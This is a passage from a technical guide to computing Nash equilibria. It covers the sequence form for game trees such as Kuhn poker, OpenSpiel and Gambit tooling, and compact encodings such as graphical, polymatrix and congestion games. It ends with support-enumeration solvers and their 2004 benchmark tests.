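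Merging equivalent strategies does not help when a player's information sets depend on what the player learns rather than on the player's own earlier moves. A player who sees one of 52 cards and then chooses between two actions has 2⁵² strategies, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, and no two of them are equivalent.

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has both kinds of information set. Each of two players puts one coin in the pot and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Player 1 checks or bets another coin. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets. A second check ends the hand, and after a bet player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

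Both players have six information sets, two for each card, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 strategies. If player 1 plans to bet, the reply to a later bet is irrelevant, which leaves three plans per card: bet, check and fold, or check and call. That gives 3³ = 27 reduced strategies. Player 1's move determines which of player 2's two information sets for a card is reached, so all 64 of player 2's strategies remain. The table has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells, although the game has only 30 endpoints.

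A larger deck with no other change to the rules makes the difference much greater:

| Cards in deck | Player 1's reduced strategies | Player 2's strategies | Endpoints | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 30 | 13 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 100 | 21 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 67,108,864 | 780 | 53 |

### Sequences and realisation weights

The last column counts sequences, which the sequence form uses instead of strategies. A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree, and it is empty if the player has not moved yet. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has four non-empty sequences for each card: bet, check, check–fold and check–call. Player 2 also has four for each card: check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet. With three cards and the empty sequence, that makes 13 for each player. Because each non-empty sequence ends with a particular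 action at a particular information set, no player can have more sequences than the tree has nodes.

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, used the sequence form to find equilibria of two-player game trees without building the payoff table. They presented related work at a conference in 1994. The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent construction for zero-sum games in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades.

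Each sequence has a realisation weight, the probability that the player makes all the moves in it when given the chance. The weights must satisfy three conditions:

- The empty sequence has weight 1.
- At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it.
- No weight is negative.

For player 1 with a queen, these conditions give

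- x(bet) + x(check) = 1
- x(check–fold) + x(check–call) = x(check).

In one equilibrium, player 1 always checks with a queen and calls a bet a third of the time, so the four weights are 0 for bet, 1 for check, 2/3 for check–fold and 1/3 for check–call. A program recovers the probability of a move by dividing the weight of the sequence that ends with it by the weight of the sequence before it. If check had weight 0.6 and check–call 0.15, player 1 would call a bet with probability 0.15/0.6 = 0.25.

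The reason for using weights instead of these probabilities is that they keep the problem linear. The probability of a player's path through the tree is a product of that player's move probabilities, but it is a single weight. With two players, the expected payoff is the sum over endpoints of

chance probability × player 1's weight × player 2's weight × payoff.

Once one player's weights are fixed, this is linear in the other's, just as it is in a two-player table.

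### Why the players must remember their moves

The second condition makes sense only if a single sequence leads to each information set. This requirement is called perfect recall, and it means that players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

Suppose a player chooses A or B, forgets the choice, and then chooses A or B again. Two different sequences now lead to the second information set. If the player randomises separately at each point, the chance of a second A must be the same after either first move, which requires

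x(AA) × x(BB) = x(AB) × x(BA).

This condition multiplies weights together, so the linear methods no longer work. The usual example outside theory is a bridge partnership. Treated as one player, it "forgets" one partner's hand whenever the other partner moves. Since version 17.0.0-beta.1, Gambit can report whether a given player has perfect recall.

### A linear program for zero-sum trees

Player 1's weights form a vector x that satisfies Ex = e, and player 2's form a vector y that satisfies Fy = f. The vectors e and f are each a 1 followed by zeros. The matrix A contains player 1's payoff for each pair of sequences that ends the game, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way. Player 1's expected payoff is then xᵀAy.

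In a zero-sum game, player 1 wants the x with the best guarantee. For a given x, player 2 solves a linear program:

minimise (xᵀA)y subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Player 1 therefore has to maximise a minimum, which is not yet a linear program. Linear-programming duality replaces the inner minimum with a maximum of equal value:

maximise fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx.

Both steps are now maximisations, so player 1 can choose x and q together:

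maximise fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

The vector q has one number for the game as a whole, q₀, and one for each of player 2's information sets. In one-card poker, Bob has a single information set, and the program is to maximise q₀ subject to

- q₀ ≤ q₁ − ½x(king, fold) − ½x(queen, fold)
- q₁ ≤ x(king, raise) − x(queen, raise), for when Bob matches
- q₁ ≤ ½x(king, raise) + ½x(queen, raise), for when Bob folds
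- x(king, raise) + x(king, fold) = 1
- x(queen, raise) + x(queen, fold) = 1, with no weight negative.

In the solution, Alice always raises with a king and raises a third of the time with a queen. Both of Bob's actions then give q₁ = 2/3, and Alice's expected payoff is q₀ = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

For Kuhn poker, the linear program has 20 variables, 13 inequalities and 7 equations. In equilibrium, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a coin per hand. With a 13-card deck, the program would have 80 variables, while the payoff table would have about 10¹⁴ cells. Gambit's lp solves this program when it works directly on a game tree.

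### General two-player trees

If the game is not zero-sum, each player's weights must be a best response to the other's. Let B be player 2's payoff matrix. The same duality argument, applied to each player separately, gives two lists of slack variables:

- r = Eᵀp − Ay, with r ≥ 0
- s = Fᵀq − Bᵀx, with s ≥ 0.

A slack measures how much worse a sequence does than the best alternative at its last information set. In equilibrium, every sequence has zero weight, zero slack or both. Together with the constraints Ex = e, Fy = f and non-negative weights, this condition forms a linear complementarity problem like the one for tables, but about as large as the tree.

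Hou uses a game from von Stengel and colleagues that shows how the conditions work. Player 1 chooses L or R, and after R chooses S or T. After S, chance tosses a coin. Player 2 chooses a or b at one information set, reached by L or by S and heads, and d or f at another, reached by S and tails or by T. These are the payoffs for each pair of sequences, with the coin toss already included:

| | a | b | d | f |
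|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | – | – |
| R, S | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| R, T | – | – | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

A dash means that the pair never ends the game. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays R, followed by S with probability 1/3 and T with probability 2/3. Player 2 plays b at the first information set and d with probability 2/3 at the second. Player 1 earns 12 × 1/3 = 4 from S and 6 × 2/3 = 4 from T, so both have zero slack. Player 1 would earn 3 from L, so L has a slack of 1 and a weight of 0. Player 2 earns 5/3 from b, nothing from a, and 2/3 from either d or f.

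In infinitely many other equilibria, player 1 plays L and player 2 answers with a. The game then never reaches the second information set, and player 2 can plan to play d there with any probability from 1/12 to 1. If that probability were below 1/12, player 1 would do better by switching to R and S.

The Lemke–Howson method cannot start on this problem because it begins by dropping one label, and each label belongs to a whole pure strategy, which may involve several sequences. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel instead used Lemke's more general pivoting algorithm, and Gambit's lcp also uses it for game trees.

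*Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) presents a version that can start from any pair of strategies. If the starting strategies give every pure strategy positive probability, the equilibrium it reaches also survives some small mistakes by the players. In the paper's experiments, the sequence form could handle larger games than the reduced table could.

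### Trees with three or more players

With a third player, the expected payoff involves products of three weights, so the equilibrium conditions are polynomial even in the sequence form. Gambit has two main ways to work directly on such trees.

The first is enumpoly, which searches for equilibria one support at a time. For a tree, a support is a set of actions that players may use, and it determines which endpoints they can reach. The solver works in four steps:

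1. Choose a set of actions and remove the rest of the tree.
2. Write equations that make each player indifferent between the remaining sequences.
3. Divide the space of possible weights into smaller and smaller cells, until each contains one solution or none.
4. For each solution, look for choices at the unreached information sets that make the whole profile an equilibrium.

If step 4 succeeds, enumpoly returns one example, though there are usually infinitely many ways to fill in the unreached parts. Before version 16.6, it could spend a very long time on solutions where some of the chosen actions had zero probability. It now skips these solutions because they also appear under a smaller support.

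The second is the logit solver, which uses the agent form. The agent form treats every information set as a separate player, or agent, with the same payoffs as the original player. The number of unknowns then depends on the number of actions, not complete plans.

However, an equilibrium among agents may not be an equilibrium among players. Suppose one player can stop and get 1, or continue and then choose A for 0 or B for 2. The plan "stop, and choose A if I ever continue" is an equilibrium among the agents. The first agent would get 0 by continuing, and the second agent's choice makes no difference because play has stopped. But the player can change both moves together and get 2 instead of 1.

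The logit path avoids this problem because every action along it has positive probability. The second agent therefore gets to move, and chooses B more often as mistakes become rarer. Solvers that check only for stability among agents can still run into it. Since version 16.5, their Python functions have had separate names, `enumpure_agent_solve` and `liap_agent_solve`, so that users don't mistake one kind of equilibrium for the other.

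Hou's path-following method also works on the sequence form for any number of players, and other researchers turn the problem into a quadratic program. Gambit's simpdiv, ipa and gnm still need the payoff table.

### OpenSpiel: the rules as code

Even a tree that is small compared with its table can be too large to write down. OpenSpiel, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, stores a game's rules as a program instead. OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) calls these "procedural extensive-form games". The following code starts a three-player version of Kuhn poker:

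```
import pyspiel

game = pyspiel.load_game("kuhn_poker(players=3)")
state = game.new_initial_state()
state.chance_outcomes()
state.apply_action(0)
```

The `game` object holds general facts, such as the number of players. The `state` object holds one position and has functions that list the possible moves and make one. Here `chance_outcomes` lists the cards that the first player could receive, with their probabilities, and `apply_action(0)` deals the first card listed. A program creates positions as it needs them, so the library can include chess, Go and bridge. The number of players is a setting, whereas a .efg file describes one fixed game.

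Most of OpenSpiel's algorithms improve strategies through repeated play or repeated passes through the tree. One of the best known is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. For each action at an information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the player's current mixture, with each amount weighted by the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that set. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

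In one-card poker, suppose Alice and Bob begin by choosing each action half the time:

1. With a queen, raising earns Alice −0.5 and folding −1, while the mixture earns −0.75. Multiplied by the 1/2 chance of a queen, the totals are +0.125 for raising and −0.125 for folding. Alice will therefore always bluff in round 2. Bob's totals favour matching.
2. Bob now always matches, so a bluff earns −2 and folding would have saved 1. This adds 0.5 to the total for folding, which becomes 0.375. The total for raising stays at 0.125.
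3. Alice bluffs with probability 0.125/(0.125 + 0.375) = 0.25.

The bluffing probability has gone from 0.5 to 1 to 0.25. The strategies in individual rounds need not converge, but in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

The Gambit Project's *Using Gambit with OpenSpiel* shows a similar effect in rock-paper-scissors. It uses replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that do well become more common. A population that starts with 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors circles around the equilibrium without reaching it, while its average over time moves towards one third of each. Gambit's lcp returns exactly 1/3 for each.

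Iterative methods give up exactness to handle larger games. The standard error bound for counterfactual regret minimisation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing the error tenfold may take a hundred times as many rounds. The guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium also does not extend to general games, such as those with three or more players. OpenSpiel does have some exact tools, including a sequence-form linear-programming solver that Google DeepMind's *Releases* lists among the additions in version 0.3.0.

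### Moving games between Gambit and OpenSpiel

Since version 16.7.0, released on 11 July 2026, Gambit has been able to build a game directly from OpenSpiel's rules:

```
g = gbt.catalog.generate_openspiel("tiny_hanabi")
eqm = gbt.nash.lcp_solve(g).equilibria[0]
```

Tiny Hanabi is a small cooperative card game. Its first player has two information sets and its second has six. Each information set has three actions, so the second player has 3⁶ = 729 strategies but only 19 sequences.

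The Gambit Project's *Catalog of games* explains that OpenSpiel exports the game in .efg or .nfg format and Gambit then loads it. The whole tree or table must therefore fit in memory, which rules out chess and most of OpenSpiel's other well-known games. The function raises an error if a game cannot be exported in either format. It requires the `open_spiel` package, which the catalog page lists as unavailable on Windows. According to the Gambit Project's *pygambit.catalog.generate_openspiel*, users can pass settings to OpenSpiel, such as the number of coins in the Blotto game.

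The tutorial also trains two learning programs on Tiny Hanabi for 30,000 rounds and compares their play with Gambit's equilibrium. Each program earns a payoff of 10, and their moves match the equilibrium. But one playthrough reaches only one of the second player's six information sets, so the match is little evidence of what the programs learned at the other five.

OpenSpiel can also read .efg files and play through the games, but the Gambit Project warns that OpenSpiel's reinforcement-learning algorithms cannot train on them. To train on a new game of this kind, a user has to write its rules as code.

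OpenSpiel is between major versions. Version 1.6, released in May 2025, added games but marked the Go and Rust interfaces and the algorithms based on the machine-learning library TensorFlow as unmaintained, according to OpenSpiel (2025). It also removed R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego-playing program DeepNash. Google DeepMind describes versions 1.6.1 to 1.6.11 as staging releases for OpenSpiel 2.0, prepared alongside Kaggle's Game Arena, where AI models play each other. Version 1.6.11 came out in January 2026, and the third-party package listing DepScope's *open-spiel* showed 1.6.13 as the newest version on 1 May.

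## Graphical, polymatrix, symmetric and congestion games: storing only the payoffs that differ

OpenSpiel stores large games compactly by storing their rules, but most equilibrium solvers still need the payoffs themselves in order to average them. Several encodings save space by storing repeated payoffs only once. Each relies on a pattern in the game, such as pairs of players whose choices never affect each other's payoffs, or payoffs that depend only on how many players choose each action.

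### Graphical games: only neighbours matter

*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) represents a game as a graph with one vertex for each player. A player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and the actions of neighbours in the graph, a pattern called strict independence. One of the paper's examples is a sales force whose members compete only with colleagues in adjacent regions.

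Suppose 100 shops stand in a ring around a lake, and each either opens late or closes early. A shop's profit depends on its own hours and those of the two shops beside it, so it has 2³ = 8 possible payoffs. The whole game needs 800 numbers, while the full table needs 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³². With n players, s actions each and at most d neighbours each, the size is at most

n × sᵈ⁺¹.

Doubling the number of shops only doubles the file, because the exponent contains the number of neighbours and not the number of players.

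A single player with many neighbours can make the encoding very large. If 99 shops each compete only with one supermarket, each shop has four payoffs, but the supermarket has 2¹⁰⁰. In the market-entry game from the earlier section, every firm affects every other, so the encoding is as large as the full table. Any finite game can be written as a graphical game by joining every pair of players.

### Solving a tree by passing tables

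Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm, TreeNash, for graphs without cycles. The following game shows how it works. Players A, B and C stand in a line, and each chooses heads or tails:

- A earns 1 for matching B.
- B earns 1 for matching A and 2 for matching C.
- C earns 2 for heads. For tails, C earns 3 if B plays heads and 0 otherwise.

Let a, b and c be their probabilities of heads. The algorithm starts at A, works towards C and then comes back:

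1. Find A's best responses to B. They are a = 0 if b is below 1/2, a = 1 if b is above 1/2, and any a if b is exactly 1/2.
2. Find every combination in which A and B are both playing best responses. Heads earns B 2a + 4c − 3 more than tails, which leaves the combinations in the table below.
3. Find C's best responses to B. C prefers heads if b is below 2/3 and tails if b is above 2/3. The only row that fits is the fourth, with b = 2/3 and c = 1/4.
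4. Go back along the line to read off A's strategy, which is a = 1.

| b | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3/4 |
| between 0 and 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | (3 − 4c)/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 to 1 |

In equilibrium, A always plays heads, B plays heads two thirds of the time and C a quarter of the time. On a longer line or a branching tree, the program repeats step 2 for each player in turn, and each repetition involves only that player and their neighbours.

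Probabilities are continuous, so a program needs a finite way to store these tables. The approximate version of TreeNash allows only multiples of a small step. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each player's neighbourhood contains k players, including that player, a step of

ε / (2ᵏ⁺² · k · log₂ k)

guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium. On a line, k is 3, so an ε of 0.01 requires a step of about 0.000066, and each table has about 230 million entries. This guarantee is very cautious. Kearns and colleagues use a step of 0.01 for an ε of 0.05 in their own example, which is much coarser than the formula allows.

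The program also tries every combination of the neighbours' strategies, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016), by Ortiz and Irfan, gives an approximation scheme that avoids this exponential growth for games with a bounded number of actions.

The exact version stores each table as a set of rectangles, some of which may be just lines or points. Each of the five rows above is one such rectangle. The number of rectangles can grow as fast as 3ⁿ, so this version may take exponential time.

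### The error in the fast exact algorithm

Littman, Kearns and Singh soon proposed a faster exact method in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*. The method keeps only one value of b for each value of c, except at breakpoints, where b jumps from one value to another and any b between the two is allowed. This keeps the tables small, and the running time is roughly proportional to n² log n when the number of neighbours is fixed.

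However, *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) showed that the result is not always an equilibrium. The method fails on the game with A, B and C. For B, the method keeps b = 0 when c is below 3/4, b = 1 when c is above 3/4, and any b between 0 and 1 when c = 3/4. C is willing to mix only if b = 2/3, so the method returns b = 2/3, c = 3/4 and a = 1. B then earns 2 more from heads than from tails but plays tails a third of the time, so B has a regret of 2/3. The full table shows the mistake, because it never pairs c = 3/4 with b = 2/3.

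Keeping more of the table fixes the error but can take exponential time. Elkind and colleagues proved that any method that makes one pass in each direction takes exponential time on some trees, even when nobody has many neighbours. For two-action games on a line, they gave an exact method that takes quadratic time. They also gave a polynomial-time method for any two-action game where nobody has more than two neighbours, such as the game with 100 shops around the lake.

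Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg note in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that two-action games on trees always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, unlike some other games with three or more players. But the equilibrium with the highest total payoff may still be irrational. In a three-player game from the paper, it requires one player to choose an action with probability √5 − 2, or about 0.236.

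### Pure equilibria on graphs that are nearly trees

Many graphs with cycles are still close to trees, as measured by treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ring. To look for a pure equilibrium in such a graph, a program can process small overlapping groups of players, storing the actions of each group's members and their neighbours. If each player has s actions and at most d neighbours, and the graph has treewidth w, the main factor in the running time is s raised to the power (d + 1)w.

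Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, show that no algorithm can remove d from this exponent unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also show that a 2015 algorithm by Thomas and van Leeuwen, which seemed to remove it, is flawed.

Lampis and Lu reduce the exponent to about (2d/3 + 1)w for treewidth and (d/2 + 1)w for pathwidth, which measures how close a graph is to a line. With two actions, six neighbours and a width of 3, the old factor is 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. The new factors are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for treewidth and 2¹² = 4,096 for pathwidth.

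The saving comes from storing fewer neighbours. As the program moves along a line of groups, it stores either the neighbours of a player that it has already reached or those it has yet to reach, whichever set is smaller. That set contains at most half of the neighbours. The program needs the whole neighbourhood only once, when the neighbours it has reached begin to outnumber the rest.

### Polymatrix games: payoffs that add up

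The supermarket with 99 competitors had 2¹⁰⁰ payoffs because in a graphical game any combination of shops can have its own effect. If each shop takes a certain amount of trade regardless of what the others do, the supermarket's payoff is a sum of the shops' separate effects.

Polymatrix games, which Gambit's ipa uses as approximations, have this pattern. The encoding stores a two-player payoff table for each pair of players, and each player uses the same action against everyone. If all pairs interact, the size is

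n(n − 1)s².

A game with ten players and five actions each needs 10 × 9 × 25 = 2,250 payoffs in polymatrix form, while the full table needs 97,656,250. *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2020) uses a graph to show which pairs of players interact, so a file can omit the tables for all other pairs. The supermarket game then needs 99 small tables with 8 payoffs each, or 792 payoffs in all.

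To compute a player's expected payoff in a polymatrix game, a program averages the payoff against each opponent separately and adds the results. The equilibrium conditions are linear because this calculation never multiplies two opponents' probabilities together. The variant of the Lemke–Howson method that solves these games dates from 1972 (Jiang 2011, *Representing and Reasoning with Large Games*).

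The market-entry game does not fit the polymatrix encoding, which requires that each rival's effect on a firm's payoff not depend on whether another rival has entered. In this game, the first rival to enter lowers a firm's payoff by 1 and the second lowers it by 2. The game would fit if three entrants each lost 1 instead of 2.

### Symmetric and anonymous games: only the counts matter

In the market-entry game, a firm cares how many rivals enter but not which ones. Under this property, called anonymity, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the configuration, the list of how many players chose each action.

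If all players also have the same actions and payoffs, the game is symmetric, and one set of payoffs serves everyone. The three-firm entry game needs six numbers: the payoffs for entering and for staying out, against zero, one or two entrants. The full table has 24. In general, the size is

s × C(n + s − 2, s − 1),

where C(n + s − 2, s − 1) is the number of ways to divide the other n − 1 players among s actions. With 100 firms and two actions, this comes to 200 numbers.

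An anonymous game lets each player have different payoffs, which makes the file n times larger. For example, in the 20-person vote from the section on .nfg files, each voter may value the motion differently, but the result depends only on the number of votes. The anonymous encoding needs 20 × 40 = 800 payoffs, while the .nfg file needs more than a million outcome numbers.

The saving is smaller when there are many actions. A symmetric game with 20 players and 13 actions needs about 1.8 billion payoffs, far fewer than the 3.8 × 10²³ in the full table but still enough to fill about 15 gigabytes. Counts cannot describe the shops around the lake, because each shop's profit depends on which two shops open late, not just how many.

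Symmetry also makes equilibria easier to find. Nash proved that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. With three actions, that strategy has only seven possible supports, regardless of the number of players. Jiang explains that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this in 2005 to find such an equilibrium in polynomial time when there are many players but few actions. Anonymous games may have no equilibrium of this kind.

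### Congestion games and why they have pure equilibria

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. Each action is a set of facilities, such as the roads along a route. The cost of using a facility depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the facilities they choose.

With n players and m facilities, the file contains

n × m costs,

together with a list of the facilities in each action. Suppose 100 drivers each choose from 20 routes through a network of 10 roads. The file needs 1,000 costs and at most 2,000 short lists of roads. The full table would need about 10¹³² payoffs.

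This encoding combines sums with anonymity. It also uses context-specific independence, meaning that whether two players affect each other depends on the actions they choose. For example, two drivers affect each other only if their routes share a road.

Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads:

| Drivers on the road | Cost to each on the short road | Cost to each on the long road |
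|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

The potential is a sum over all roads. Each road contributes its cost with one driver, plus its cost with two drivers, and so on up to the number using it. If all three drivers take the short road, the potential is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. If one moves to the long road, that driver's cost falls from 6 to 5 and the potential falls to 2 + 4 + 5 = 11.

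The two changes are always equal, because a driver who switches removes the last term for the old road, which is the driver's old cost, and adds a term for the new road, which is the driver's new cost. Every switch that benefits a driver therefore lowers the potential. There are finitely many profiles, so such switches must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. In the example, that happens after one switch. The two drivers left on the short road each have a cost of 4 and would have a cost of 5 on the long road. The third driver has a cost of 5 and would have a cost of 6 after switching back.

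This proof also implies that a game with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, can't be encoded as a congestion game, no matter how many facilities the file contains.

### Why expected payoffs matter more than file size

An encoding for general-purpose software should pass two tests. It should be able to express any game, and a program should be able to compute expected payoffs in time polynomial in the size of the encoding. All the encodings in this table pass the expected-payoff test, but only payoff tables and graphical games can express every game:

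| Encoding | Example with 20 players and 3 actions each | Numbers stored | Can express any game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | any game | 69,735,688,020 | yes |
| Graphical | players in a ring | 540 | yes |
| Polymatrix | every pair interacts | 3,420 | no |
| Symmetric | all payoffs alike | 630 | no |
| Anonymous | payoffs differ by player | 12,600 | no |
| Congestion | each player picks one of 3 roads | 60 costs | no |

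The short ID numbers that Jiang and colleagues imagined fail this test because a program must look up the full game before it can calculate anything from them. But a program can work directly from the 800 numbers of the lake game, where one shop's expected payoff is a sum of eight terms.

Many solvers repeat this calculation constantly, so its speed matters. Jiang calls a solver "black-box" if it needs only certain routines from the encoding, such as one for expected payoffs. The global Newton method and simplicial subdivision can both work this way. A programmer can replace the routine that reads a full table with one that uses the graph, and the solver then follows the same path in much less time.

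Computing the payoff Jacobian for the lake game from a full table would require summing about 10³⁴ terms. With the graph, the entries for neighbouring shops take 1,600 terms. The other entries each equal one of the 200 expected payoffs of individual actions, which take another 800 terms in total.

Jiang calls TreeNash a special-purpose algorithm. It uses the shape of the graph directly, so it works only for graphical games, but it can describe every equilibrium instead of just one.

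Jiang describes a 2006 theorem by Daskalakis and colleagues for encodings that let a program compute expected payoffs with a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. If the numbers of players and actions are also polynomial in the size of the encoding, a program can convert the game into a two-player game of polynomial size. An equilibrium of that game gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original.

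The circuit games from the first section can express any game but fail the expected-payoff test. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* compares them with graphical games and points out that the encoding affects how hard it is to answer questions about a game.

### What current software can read

Gambit has no separate file format for graphical, polymatrix, symmetric, anonymous or congestion games. A user can write out the full table, which is impossible for the 100 shops, or rewrite the game as an action-graph game, a class that includes all five types and that Gambit reads from .agg files.

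In 2011, Jiang found little public software for compact encodings apart from GameTracer, which provides the gnm and ipa methods in black-box form and is the source of Gambit's code for both. QuantEcon's Python library now stores polymatrix games as separate two-player tables and includes a solver based on the 1972 method.

Some programs use a game's structure to generate it but do not save that structure in the file. GAMUT, which generates games for testing solvers, can produce simple polymatrix games, but *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) notes that GAMUT converts them to full payoff tables. For ten players with five actions each, the full table holds about 43,000 times as many payoffs as the polymatrix form.

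## Search and optimisation solvers and their benchmark tests, 2004 to 2026

Support enumeration, unlike path-following, starts by guessing which strategies each player uses in an equilibrium, known as the player's support. The program then solves the equations that make every player indifferent among the strategies in their support, and checks whether anyone would gain by switching to a strategy outside it.

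### Support enumeration by hand

McKelvey and McLennan's three-player game with nine equilibria is small enough to solve this way on paper. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play strategy 1. Each player's payoff from strategy 1, minus the payoff from strategy 2, is

- player 1: (2q − 1)(12r − 3)
- player 2: (2p − 1)(12r − 4)
- player 3: 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2.

A player who mixes needs a difference of exactly zero. A player who always plays strategy 1 needs a difference of zero or more, and one who always plays strategy 2 needs zero or less. Each player has three possible supports, so there are 27 combinations:

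| Players who mix | Combinations of supports | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 |
| one | 12 | 0 |
| two | 6 | 3 |
| all three | 1 | 2 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 mix and player 3 always plays strategy 2, so r = 0. The indifference equations give p = q = 1/2. Player 3's payoff is then 0.5 higher from strategy 1 than from strategy 2, so this is not an equilibrium. If player 3 always plays strategy 1 instead, the same p and q give an equilibrium.

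When all three players mix, the equations have two solutions, (2/5, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/2, 2/5, 1/4). This can't happen in a two-player game without ties, where each pair of supports has at most one equilibrium. The totals match Turocy's list of nine equilibria for the game, two of them fully mixed.

### Which supports to try first

In a 10×10 game each player has 1,023 possible supports, which makes 1,046,529 pairs. A program that needs only one equilibrium can stop at the first success, so the order of the search matters a great deal. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2004), in *Simple Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, sort the pairs of a two-player game by the difference between the two support sizes, and then by their total. The search therefore goes through all the pairs of equal size first:

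| Strategies in each support | Pairs to try in a 10×10 game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 44,100 |
| 5 | 63,504 |
| 6 to 10 | 60,626 |

The other 861,774 pairs are unbalanced, and in a two-player game they can contain an equilibrium only if payoffs tie. The search tries small supports first partly because there are few of them, and partly because Andrew McLennan and Johannes Berg had shown in 2002, for one model of random games, that a given pair of supports is less likely to contain an equilibrium when the supports are larger.

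Small supports also make it easier to rule out guesses without solving any equations, because one column has to beat another against fewer rows to eliminate it. In the 3×2 game from the earlier sections, suppose player 1's support is rows 1 and 3. Column 1 gives player 2 a payoff of 3 against either row, while column 2 gives 2 or 1. Player 2 would never play column 2 against this support, so the program can skip every pair of supports that combines rows 1 and 3 with column 2. Porter and colleagues call column 2 "conditionally dominated".

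For three or more players, the search sorts supports by total size first and balance second, because unbalanced supports are common even without ties. In one of the nine equilibria above, for example, only two of the three players mix.

The search is complete, meaning it always finds an equilibrium if it runs long enough. But a game with six players with five strategies each has 31⁶ (about 888 million) combinations of supports, and with more than two players, most combinations lead to polynomial equations.

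### GAMUT and the tests of 2004

Earlier tests of equilibrium solvers had mostly used random games, in which every payoff is an independent random number. Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, in *Run the GAMUT*, searched several hundred books and papers for games that researchers had found interesting. They identified 122 sets of games and found that independent random payoffs had zero probability of producing a game from any of these sets. In a congestion game, for instance, many payoffs must be exactly equal, and independent draws from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal.

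GAMUT is a program with 35 generators for producing test games. They cover price competition between firms, voting, congestion, graphical and polymatrix games, and classics such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A user can set the number of players and often the number of strategies, and the program fills in random payoffs that fit the game's structure.

Porter and colleagues used GAMUT to compare support search with the existing solvers. They ran each solver for at most 1,800 seconds per game on 2.4 GHz Pentium machines.

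On two-player games with 300 strategies each, the opponent was Gambit's version of the Lemke–Howson method. The test used 24 kinds of game and 100 games of each:

- Support search had the lower median time on every kind.
- It solved more games on several kinds and fewer on only one, where it was behind by 6 games out of 100.
- On random games with up to 1,000 strategies, it solved all 20 games of every size, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600 strategies.

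In games with six players and five strategies each, support search had a lower median time than simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method on all 22 kinds of game, though it was not always better on average time or share of games solved. It also solved most of the random games at the two largest sizes tested, where the two older methods solved none.

Nudelman and colleagues also ran the two older methods on six-player, five-strategy games. Simplicial subdivision timed out on 24.7% of them and the global Newton method on 36.5%. Games that were slow for one method were often quick for the other. Part of the difference arose because Gambit removed dominated strategies before running simplicial subdivision, while the global Newton program did not. Removing dominated strategies is enough to solve some kinds of game.

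These results are dated, because the processors are more than twenty years old and the two-player comparison set CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, against Gambit's slower arithmetic routines. Porter and colleagues thought that CPLEX accounted for only part of the gap and that a larger part came from the games themselves. Support search looks for pure equilibria first, and in many kinds of game more than half the instances had one.

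In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) report that even the Lemke–Howson method usually found small equilibria. These used on average at most 10 of each player's 300 strategies, although one used 122. Checking for pure equilibria first would help the older solvers a lot, but Porter and colleagues think they would still lag behind.

### Cells and polynomial systems: enumpoly and PHCpack

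Gambit's enumpoly uses the same search order but continues after the first equilibrium. For each support, it splits the space of mixed strategies into cells, as it does for game trees.

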